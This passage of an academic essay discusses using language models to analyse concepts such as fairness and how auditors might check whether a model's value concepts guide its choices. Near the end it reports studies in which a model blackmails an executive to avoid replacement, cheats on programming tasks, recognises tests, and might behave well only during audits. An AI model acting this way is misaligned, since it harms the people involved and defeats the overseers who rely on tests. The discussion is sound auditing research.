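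Measurement could settle what is fair only if whatever a community calls fair is fair. This cruder view implies that the first people to call an accepted practice unfair were always mistaken, which is hard to believe in the case of slavery.

A similar gap can exist even when philosophers only want to describe people's concepts, because people can misapply them. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a programme to make money and doesn't care that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of participants said that the chairman harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. Sytsma and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation. The ordinary concept of intentional action may be partly evaluative. It may be purely descriptive, but people misapply it when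 they disapprove of someone. Or it may be purely descriptive and correctly applied, but the moral difference changes something else relevant to whether an action counts as intentional, such as which alternatives people consider.

All three explanations predict the same verdicts, so a model that reproduced the verdicts perfectly wouldn't favour any of them. Intervening on the model might not help either. If ablating its good–bad direction removed the difference between its verdicts on harm and help, that would show that evaluation influences the model's verdicts, but all three explanations allow for the same influence in people. Researchers would learn more by showing participants both versions of the story and asking whether they stand by the difference in their answers.

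### The Counterexample Game

Models can also attempt the analysis themselves by testing and revising definitions, much as Socrates and his companions did with justice. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) chose 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and forgiving, and Drucker wrote a simple definition of each. One copy of a language model looked for a counterexample to the definition, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

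Five people with philosophical or linguistic training, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced in early rounds. On average they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. All five accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun". All five rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away as a counterexample to a definition of neighbours as people in close proximity, since two miles can count as close in the countryside. Opus also accepted make-believe without rules as a game, and said that psychologists and game theorists classify it as one, but four of the five people denied that it was a game.

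Opus and the majority of the human judges agreed on 68 per cent of the counterexamples. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, here about 0.45, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.68 - 0.45}{1 - 0.45} \approx 0.42$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Pairs of human judges reached only 0.10 to 0.38. It is fairer to compare that range with Opus's agreement with individual judges, 0.23 to 0.46, than with its agreement with the majority, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. Opus agreed with individual judges about as well as they agreed with one another, but it was much too lenient. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and a person, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

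Drucker and Mahowald also ran chains of 50 rounds with three other models taking turns at random: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, and many turned into lists of special cases. Opus, acting as the judge, rated them slightly more accurate after two rounds and no better after that. The share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The models were probably repairing faults that didn't exist, because if the share had fallen for lack of flaws to find, the definitions' accuracy should have kept rising. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help.

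The accuracy ratings are the weakest part of the evidence, because they come from a judge known to be lenient about counterexamples, and no people rated the later definitions. There were also no human chains for comparison. Philosophers have improved their accounts of causation over decades, but they too might produce bloated definitions if they had to find a new counterexample every few minutes. Stronger models released since then may do better.

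### Answers and activations

Results from the Counterexample Game are poor evidence against using activations to study concepts. To do well in it, a model has to invent a case, work out what the definition implies about it and stop at the right point. A projection requires none of these skills, since researchers supply the case and read off a number. Many fluent speakers are bad at inventing counterexamples but can reliably tell whether an activity is a game, and the same may be true of models.

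Success in the game would also be poor evidence for it. Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers have written a lot about lying, consent and knowledge, so a model may produce a decent definition of these because its training data contains several. Activations can also contain associations that a model corrects before it answers, as seems to have happened with morality and grammar.

Haket and Daniels (2025), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, grouped BERT's internal vectors for the word "planet" to map how its meaning varies with context. Such a map is meant for conceptual engineers, and might show them that people use the word in several ways before they try to reform it. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, tested outputs instead, using definitions of the same word.

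### Testing a proposed definition

Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, traces the idea to Rudolf Carnap, who in 1955 imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of an individual, then asking whether the definition covers it. Allen gave GPT-4 this task with three definitions each of "planet" and "woman". For each word, Allen used 100 items with summaries from Wikipedia. Wikidata, a public database, classified half of the items under that word. GPT-4 wrote an argument about each item and then classified it. For all six definitions, its answers agreed almost perfectly with Wikidata (kappas from 0.92 to 0.96). Allen examined the 18 errors and attributed 12 to mistakes in Wikidata, which had, for example, listed a brown dwarf as a planet.

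But GPT-4 may not have been following the definitions. The definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006 covers only bodies that orbit the Sun. There are eight such planets, so most of the 50 planets from Wikidata should have failed the test, but GPT-4 rejected just one. Presumably it read "the Sun" as "a star" or applied a different concept of a planet. The results for "woman" suggest the same problem. Under Haslanger's definition, someone is a woman only if society treats her supposed female features as a reason to give her a subordinate position, and this contributes to her oppression. Wikipedia summaries seldom include this information, yet GPT-4 classified 48 of the 50 women as women.

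Researchers could check this by replacing "planet" with an invented word. A model that was applying the definition would give the same answers, while one that relied on the familiar word would do much worse.

Agreement with a database is also the wrong goal for a definition that is supposed to change how people classify things. Haslanger's definition is meant to help people fight injustice, and it could succeed at that while classifying many individuals differently from Wikidata. A list of the cases that rival definitions classify differently would be more useful, because it would give their defenders specific cases to argue about. Models are well suited to producing such lists, because a person can check each case quickly.

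### Intuitions that need not match ours

Most researchers who give thought experiments to models hope to predict what people would say. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* proposes instead that a model might be a better source of intuitions than people are, if it understood the case and ignored irrelevant details such as the order of the questions. People often misunderstand a thought experiment or react to such details. In a test on free will and determinism, models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but framing and question order still affected the models' answers. The paper concludes that models are not yet reliable enough for this use.

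Some philosophers defend their own intuitions in a similar way. *The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* argues that training improves philosophers' intuitions by enabling them to understand the issues correctly. But understanding a case doesn't always determine a verdict on it. The trade unionist and the factory owner may both understand a bonus scheme perfectly and still disagree about whether it is fair.

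Whether artificial intuitions need any link to human ones depends on the project. If the aim is to describe our concept of free will, they should at least predict what people would say once they understood the case. Researchers could test this by explaining the case until participants pass a comprehension check, then seeing whether their answers move towards the model's. If the aim is to find out what free will is, we would need some reason to think that the model's answers tend to be correct, and we have no known correct answers to check them against. For conceptual engineering, the source hardly matters, because a distinction that comes from a model is worth adopting if it proves useful.

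Models' answers about cases have tended to vary less than people's. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight studies with four models that are now old. On Knobe's story, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always answered that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and never that he helped it intentionally. In a study of deception, GPT-4's average verdicts correlated with people's at 0.96, but its answers to each case varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.16, against 0.53 for people).

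Cui and colleagues' larger set of replications also found effects in models that people didn't show, as did *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026). A defender of artificial intuitions could take the uniform answers as a sign that models apply concepts more consistently, but a model might equally be settling on the most common answer. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that models' outputs are largely retrospective and reflect the views in their training text. Knobe's result is so well known that a model could reproduce it from descriptions of the experiment, without having a concept of intentional action like ours.

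### Two analyses of fairness, tested

A philosopher could combine activations with human judgements. Suppose, for example, that two philosophers disagree about when a division of something several people produced together is fair. One says it is fair if and only if the shares match what each person contributed. The other says it is fair if and only if everyone freely agreed beforehand to the rule for dividing it.

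The researchers write 50 short stories, each in four versions. In one story, Ana works twice as many hours as Ben at a café. Their shares of the tips either match their hours, at two to one, or don't, and they either agreed to the rule for splitting the tips or had it imposed by the owner. The mismatched shares are equal in half of the stories and favour the person who did less in the other half, so that a mismatch doesn't always mean equal shares. The analyses give different verdicts on two versions, one where the shares match but the owner imposed the rule, and one where the shares don't match but Ana and Ben agreed to the rule.

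Next, the researchers find a fair–unfair direction from unrelated cases, such as honest and bribed referees, with pleasant and unpleasant examples of each kind. They avoid cases about contributions or agreements, which could build one of the analyses into the direction. They rescale the projections so that stories that satisfy both analyses average 1 and stories that satisfy neither average 0. The analyses then make definite predictions, which the researchers write down before they measure anything. Finally, a sample of people judges the same stories, and each person sees all four versions, spread over different stories. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

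| Version | Contribution analysis | Agreement analysis | Average projection | People who call it fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares match, rule agreed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Shares match, rule imposed | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 70% |
| Shares don't match, rule agreed | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 55% |
| Shares don't match, rule imposed | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 5% |

The projections alone suggest that fairness has no strict conditions, but people's individual answers could undermine that conclusion. Matching shares seem to add 0.65 and agreement 0.35, as we would expect if fairness were a list of weighted considerations. But suppose that 45 per cent of people call only the matching, imposed division fair, 30 per cent call only the mismatched, agreed one fair, and 25 per cent call both fair. The averages are still 70 and 55 per cent, yet three-quarters of people judge the two disputed versions exactly as one analysis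 or the other does. The philosophers should then conclude that each has described the concept of part of the population, and the weighted account would be wrong about most people.

A more one-sided survey would move them further. If 90 per cent of people called the matching, imposed division fair and only 10 per cent the mismatched, agreed one, the agreement analysis would be in serious trouble as an account of the ordinary concept. The projections would add little to this. Suppose a philosopher starts with a probability of 0.5 that most people follow the contribution analysis. The projections favour this with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4, as in the earlier example about hourly pay, and the survey favours it with likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05. If their errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is

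$$\frac{0.8}{0.4} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 38$$

This raises the probability to 38/39, or about 0.97. The survey alone would have raised it to 0.95, and the projections alone to only 0.67.

The model could contribute more by leading researchers to a distinction that neither philosopher had considered. Suppose the researchers compute projections for another thousand stories and notice that agreement affects the projections much more when people are dividing night shifts than when they are dividing tips. They write new stories about burdens and rewards and ask people about them. If people's answers show the same pattern, neither analysis is complete, because both treat burdens and rewards alike. The evidence for this would be people's answers, since the projections only supplied the idea.

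If this direction's scores didn't match the people's judgements about the original stories, the mismatch would give neither philosopher a reason to change their analysis. They would learn only that the direction is a poor guide to people's judgements about dividing things, and that they should ignore its scores for the other thousand stories.

Some philosophers could reasonably reject an analysis even if a survey strongly favoured it. Suppose 90 per cent of people sided with the agreement analysis. A realist who favours the contribution analysis could say they are confusing fairness with having no right to complain. On this view, Ben has no right to complain about a split he agreed to, but it may still be unfair to him. The researchers can test this by asking separately whether the split was fair and whether Ben has a right to complain. If many people say it was unfair but he has no right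 to complain, the realist can attribute much of the original result to that confusion. If they still call it fair, the realist needs another reason to think they are wrong.

A conceptual engineer might argue that workplaces would have fewer disputes if everyone used "fair" as the agreement analysis says. The survey couldn't refute this, but it would show how much people would have to change their use of the word. Given the figures in the table, 70 per cent of people would have to stop calling a division fair when the shares match but the owner imposed the rule.

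## Checking whether an AI's value concepts match ours

A philosopher can take ideas from a model and use people's answers to choose between analyses of fairness, but an auditor wants to know about the model itself. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draw up its night-shift rota. Researchers find a fair–unfair direction in the model's activations, and its scores agree with the nurses' judgements on every case they try. The hospital still doesn't know whether this direction affects the rotas. To know that, it needs premise 6, that the concept researchers read off is the one that guides the model's choices.

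### Concepts before values

Value alignment means getting AI systems to act on human values. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that it depends on concept alignment, which means that the system represents a situation as the people in it do. What people want depends on the concepts they use to understand the situation. If you see someone standing in a bike lane and wrongly assume they know what a bike lane is, you might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

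The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone wants from what they do. The usual methods assume that the person knows how their surroundings work and plans accordingly. Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant.

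Suppose an observer watches three trips. On one, the bakery is on an open street and Alice goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite nine times in ten. The probability of seeing these trips depends on what she prefers and what she knows:

| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three trips |
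|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who takes it for granted that Alice knows about the building considers only the top two rows. Starting from even odds, this observer ends up 90 per cent sure that she prefers the restaurant (0.081/0.09). An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely ends up 83 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery (0.909/1.09). In general, the better observer calculates

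$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

where $R$ is what the person wants, $\tilde{T}$ is how they think their surroundings work, and $\zeta$ is what they did.

Rane and colleagues simulated both observers using mazes in which some travellers overlooked shortcuts. In the hardest scenario, the traveller reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The observer that ignored the traveller's concepts was confidently wrong, while the one that took them into account was right. Of 100 people given the same task, 70 per cent were right in this scenario and at least 98 per cent in the other three. People's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that took concepts into account and at 0.76 with those of the other, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. Participants also knew from the instructions that some travellers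 miss the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's concepts, but not that they do so unprompted.

The example doesn't show that an observer has to share Alice's concepts. The observer who misunderstands her has a more accurate picture of the town than she does, and only needs to realise that her picture is different. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child could both want equal shares of juice and still disagree about whether the shares are equal. The adult can predict that the child will complain by knowing how the child judges, without judging the same way.

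The hospital's model needs both to have the same concept of a fair rota as the nurses and to use that concept when it assigns shifts.

### Four kinds of match

A model's concept of fairness can match people's in four ways:

| Kind of match | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | Calls the same cases fair or unfair | Says it is unfair for one nurse to work every Christmas |
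| Same relations to other concepts | Connects fairness with promises, needs and so on as people do | Treats a broken promise about shifts as a reason to call the rota unfair |
| Same role in choice | Counts unfairness against an option as people do | Doesn't give one nurse every Christmas, even if that rota is the easiest to produce |
| Same response to new cases and correction | Extends and revises its verdicts as people would | Changes its verdict on learning that the nurse asked for those shifts |

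Most experiments so far have tested verdicts or relations, and tests of relations often compare tables of similarities. Steering experiments usually test whether a direction affects what the model says about fairness, but a match in role requires the direction to affect what the model does.

Matching people exactly may not be the right goal for how a value concept affects an AI's choices. People sometimes choose what they know is unfair because it is convenient, and the hospital may reasonably want its model to do this less often than a tired manager would.

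### The same role with different verdicts

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment in which moral words play the same role in two communities but the communities reach different verdicts. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes it, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever brings about the most happiness overall, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply it to what they could will as a universal law. Each community resents anyone who fails to do what it calls good. Suppose someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge to block it. The first community would say that pushing him is right, the second would say that it is wrong, and each would act on its judgment.

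Horgan and Timmons argued against a version of externalism on which a moral word refers to whatever property causes people to use it. On that theory, the two communities mean different things by "right", just as Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth mean different things by "water", so they wouldn't actually be disagreeing about whether to push the man. But they seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is wrong about moral words.

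Defenders of such theories reply that the story leaves out too much detail. According to *Moore on Twin Earth*, once we fill in the details, the people on Moral Twin Earth either agree with us or aren't making moral judgements. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) suggests separating moral judgements from the final "ought" before someone acts. The communities could then mean different things by their moral words and still be in conflict over what to do.

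An auditor doesn't need to settle whether a model has our concept of right if the model uses "right" to guide its actions as we do but disagrees with us about which acts are right. Such a model is dangerous either way. If it reliably does what it calls right and calls pushing the man right, it will push him. A model that didn't act on its judgments of what is right might leave him alone. The question matters more for deciding how to correct the model. If it has our concept and has made a mistake, our reasons could correct it, but if it has another concept, they may be irrelevant to the question it is answering.

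Moral Twin Earth also helps show what kind of correction a model should accept. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, imagines that you wake up in an alien hospital after a crash and tell the nurse that pushing the man would be wrong. The nurse replies that you come from the planet where happiness governs the use of moral words, and that the crash has probably scrambled your judgement. Such news about your community would settle whether water is H₂O or XYZ, but it doesn't seem to settle whether pushing the man is right. Similarly, Sinhababu argues that sexism and racism still wouldn't be right even if they turned out to be the strongest influences on moral language across all of history.

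A model with our concept of fairness should likewise change its verdict on the rota if it is told that the nurse asked to work every Christmas. It might give some weight to most people calling such rotas fair, but it shouldn't treat that as decisive. A model that always followed the majority would have a concept of what people call fair, rather than of fairness.

### Representing a value without having it

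Knowing a set of norms doesn't commit anyone to following them. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know both communities' norms and still have to decide which to consult. Language models are in a similar position because their training text describes many rival standards. A model may represent the nurses', the managers' and several philosophers' concepts of fairness, so finding the nurses' concept in its activations doesn't show that the model uses that one.

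It may also use none of them. Imagine an agent that knows exactly which rotas the nurses would call fair and why, but doesn't care. Suppose agents choose the rota with the highest value of

$$V = S + wF$$

where $S$ is the number of staff hours it saves, $F$ is 1 if the rota is fair and 0 if it isn't, and $w$ is how much the agent cares about fairness. One rota is fair and saves two hours, and another is unfair and saves five.

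| Agent | Weight on fairness | Fair rota | Unfair rota | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 4 | 6 | 5 | Fair |
| Half-hearted | 2 | 4 | 5 | Unfair |
| Indifferent | 0 | 2 | 5 | Unfair |
| Hostile | −4 | −2 | 5 | Unfair |

All four agents represent $F$ in the same way, so a probe for fairness would give the same readings for each. The half-hearted and indifferent agents also make the same choice here. An auditor can tell them apart by varying the hours the unfair rota saves, because the point at which an agent switches to the fair rota shows how much weight it gives to fairness. If the unfair rota saved only three and a half hours, the half-hearted agent would switch and the indifferent agent wouldn't.

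Some philosophers would deny that an agent that doesn't care about fairness could really have the concept. Sinhababu considers an astronaut who concludes that pushing the man is morally right and then decides not to care that much about morality. Philosophers can reasonably ask whether this counts as a sincere moral judgement, but the hospital's rota would be unfair either way.

### Emotion directions that change choices

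The most detailed test of whether a model's concepts affect its choices is about emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

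The resulting directions are arranged much as people arrange emotions. Psychologists usually describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). For the 45 of 171 emotions with human ratings, positions on the directions' first principal component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising and treat it as a sanity check. The directions respond to meaning as well as wording. The "terrified" direction was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000 in an otherwise identical message.

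To test whether the directions play a role in the model's choices, the team listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every pair, with each pair presented in both orders. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more active the "blissful" direction was when the model read about an activity, the higher the activity tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

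The team then steered the model along a direction while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of preferring an activity that is $d$ points ahead of another is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If the model was equally likely to choose either of two activities before steering, a gain of 212 points would make it choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time, and a loss of 303 points about 15 per cent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect was strongly correlated (0.85) with the emotion's original correlation with preference.

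This is good evidence that the directions can influence the model's choices in the way we'd expect the corresponding emotions to. However, the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, so they may have had more influence than the directions normally do. The choices were also only answers to questions about preferences. And the results might reflect a general sense of good and bad more than anything specific to bliss or hostility.

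Another of the team's experiments addresses much of this. The model played an email assistant that learns a company is about to replace it and the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Steering towards "desperate", at a tenth of the strength used in the preference test, raised this to 72 per cent, and steering towards "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results. The team had to use an earlier version of the model, because the released one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

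Sofroniew and colleagues warn against treating the directions as the model's own lasting moods. The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses them for any character, including the user and people in stories. When they renamed the two speakers in a conversation "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found nearly the same directions. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

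Similarly, a fairness direction might be strongly active while the model reads a nurse's complaint because the nurse is thinking about fairness. To learn whether fairness affects the model's own choice, auditors would have to intervene on the direction while the model assigns the shifts.

### When cues and virtues conflict

An AI assistant often has to work out what someone values from their past choices. Suppose you keep choosing doctors who explain the treatment options thoroughly, and by coincidence they all specialise in family medicine. An assistant that understood your reasons would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that didn't might recommend only family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models to see which of these two assistants they were more like.

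Each test began with 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, a user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the writing styles and asked the models which tool the user would choose. The models predicted the choice that fitted the value only 30 per cent of the time. All nine did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they were mostly following the superficial feature.

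Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Reasoning step by step lowered the figure to 25 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Telling the models to generalise from the value raised it only to 33 per cent. But the models did well when the researchers told them which values were involved. They were much better at recognising a value in an option than at inferring it from someone's choices, so a test that checked only their verdicts would have missed the problem.

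The benchmark has no correct answers, because the value and the style explain the user's past choices equally well. Style is also easier to notice, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge. People picked the expected option 91 per cent of the time, but only after the researchers had told them what the user valued. Nobody tested people on the models' task, so we don't know whether they would do much better than 30 per cent. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The swapping method will probably be more useful than the score.

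This benchmark tests whether models can infer other people's values. *Virtue Semantics* examines the models' own values, using several methods to score how much a model values each virtue. The methods didn't fully agree when applied to versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. Even for the most consistent model, the scores didn't closely match its choices in simple dilemmas where virtues conflicted.

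The models may not have stable values, but a single number for each virtue may also be too simple. Someone who cares more about honesty than kindness might still tell a friend that a bad haircut looks nice, because little depends on the truth. People and models both weigh the two virtues differently as the stakes change. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) instead uses dilemmas with several defensible responses and describes the priorities expressed in a model's responses. Such a profile is closer to the choices an auditor wants to predict, but the auditor would still have to test it on new dilemmas.

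### Reading attitudes as well as concepts

Probes and sparse autoencoders mostly show which concepts are active in a model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the complete proposition, we still need to know the model's attitude to it. A model that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group may be well informed, but one that has this as a goal is dangerous.

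Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, a system that would record a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it works. While the model drew up the rota, the log might contain one of these entries:

- Goal: the rota is fair.
- Belief: the nurses want a fair rota.
- Belief: the manager will check whether the rota is fair.

A probe for fairness could be equally active in each case, although the model aims at fairness only in the first.

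Nobody can build such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Researchers have made the most progress with belief. In one experiment, a network learned to play the board game Othello, and probes could detect from its activations whether a certain square held a black tile. When researchers edited the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that fit a white tile being there. But someone had to think of that proposition and train a probe for it, whereas a useful log would also have to include goals that nobody anticipated.

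Chalmers describes a common principle for identifying desires, which is roughly that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Researchers can apply this principle by changing what a model believes and checking whether its actions change accordingly. For example, if a model is drawing up a rota for nurses, they could tell it that some nurses have secretly been covering extra shifts. If the model aims at a fair rota, it should give those nurses fewer shifts, even if the manager would never find out.

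This is already a test of behaviour, and Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research should begin with behaviour. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means relying on it for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent during a trial without believing it. What people accept varies with their situation and what is at stake, while their beliefs mostly respond to evidence. A probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true could respond to both belief and acceptance. To distinguish them, researchers have to see what the model does across many situations.

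Friedman and Duede compare this to the study of flight. Someone who examined a single ostrich feather without first watching birds would probably never guess that birds fly, or that feathers help them fly. For language models, they recommend varying the training or standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

This is a good way to find out which differences matter, but the same behaviour can have different causes. A model might produce fair rotas because it gives weight to fairness or because it expects the manager to check. Telling it that nobody will check might not settle which, because it might not believe this. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail test, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence about what it would do in a real company. The cause of a model's behaviour can also be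 missing from what it writes. On programming tasks with no honest solution, steering the model towards "desperate" greatly increased cheating, often without any sign of desperation in its writing.

Friedman and Duede's argument is strongest as advice to study a model's behaviour first, and they don't reject work on activations. Behaviour in varied situations can show that a model favours fair rotas, and can rule out some explanations for why it does. Intervening on activations can then help to separate the explanations that remain.

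### An audit for the hospital

The hospital first has to decide whose concept of fairness the model should match. Suppose it chooses the nurses' and asks a random sample of them to judge the test cases. If they split evenly on a case, the auditor should record the split and not count either verdict as an error.

The auditor then runs these tests in order:

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
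|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts:** judge varied rotas, described in several ways | The model can sort rotas as the nurses do | It lacks their concept or misunderstands the question |
| **Relations:** add a promise, a request or an illness to a case | Its verdicts depend on the same considerations as the nurses' | Its verdicts may agree for the wrong reasons |
| **New cases and correction:** separate fairness from familiar cues, then add new facts or mere pressure | Its concept extends to unfamiliar cases and responds to reasons | It relies on surface cues or gives way to pressure |
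| **Role in choice:** draw up rotas without any mention of fairness | Something makes it favour fair rotas in these conditions | Fairness has too little weight in its choices |
| **Cause:** ablate the fairness direction while it draws up rotas | The concept that researchers found guides its choices | It is guided by something else, or researchers found the wrong direction |

Testing in this order makes failures easier to interpret. If the auditor started with the finished rotas and found an unfair one, the model might give no weight to fairness or might have failed to detect the problem. Once the model has passed the first three tests, a failure to detect the problem is much less likely.

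Asking for verdicts in several wordings and formats also checks whether the model is consistent. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) assumes that having a value requires such consistency. The model only needs to be about as consistent as the nurses are when the auditor asks some of them twice.

In the test of role in choice, the auditor should vary how many hours an unfair rota would save, to find the point at which the model starts to produce unfair rotas. The auditor should also vary whether the rotas seem likely to be checked. The number of rotas matters too. If one rota in a hundred were unfair, a random sample of 300 would contain no unfair rotas with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding none in such a sample is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, at least for rotas like those in the sample.

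Only the test of cause bears directly on premise 6. If ablating the direction makes the rotas less fair but still complete and legal, the direction probably helps the model produce fair rotas. If nothing changes, the model may still use a concept of fairness, since it could store the concept in a form that the researchers missed. The hospital might reasonably use a model that passed every test except this one, but it would have less reason to trust the model in situations unlike those tested, because it wouldn't know why the rotas had been fair.

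A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the developer trains the model further to save more staff hours, and its weight on fairness falls from 4 to 2. It will still classify the same rotas as fair, for the same reasons, but it will now choose the unfair one. Real training can have this kind of effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much the same preferences among the 64 activities as the post-trained version, except that post-training made harmful activities less attractive. Further training could presumably reverse such a change, and repeating only the test of verdicts might not reveal the reversal.

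The auditor should also find the fairness direction again after each round of training, because it may have moved. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion directions before and after post-training. They assumed the directions kept their meaning and didn't measure how far they might have shifted. If the fairness direction had turned by 60 degrees, its cosine similarity with the old one would be only 0.5. Ablating the old direction might then have little effect, even if the model relied on fairness as much as before.

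Each audit needs new cases, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Rewarding the model for passing would be even worse. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might only teach it to conceal them. Similarly, a model rewarded for its audit results might learn to recognise audits and produce fair rotas only during audits.
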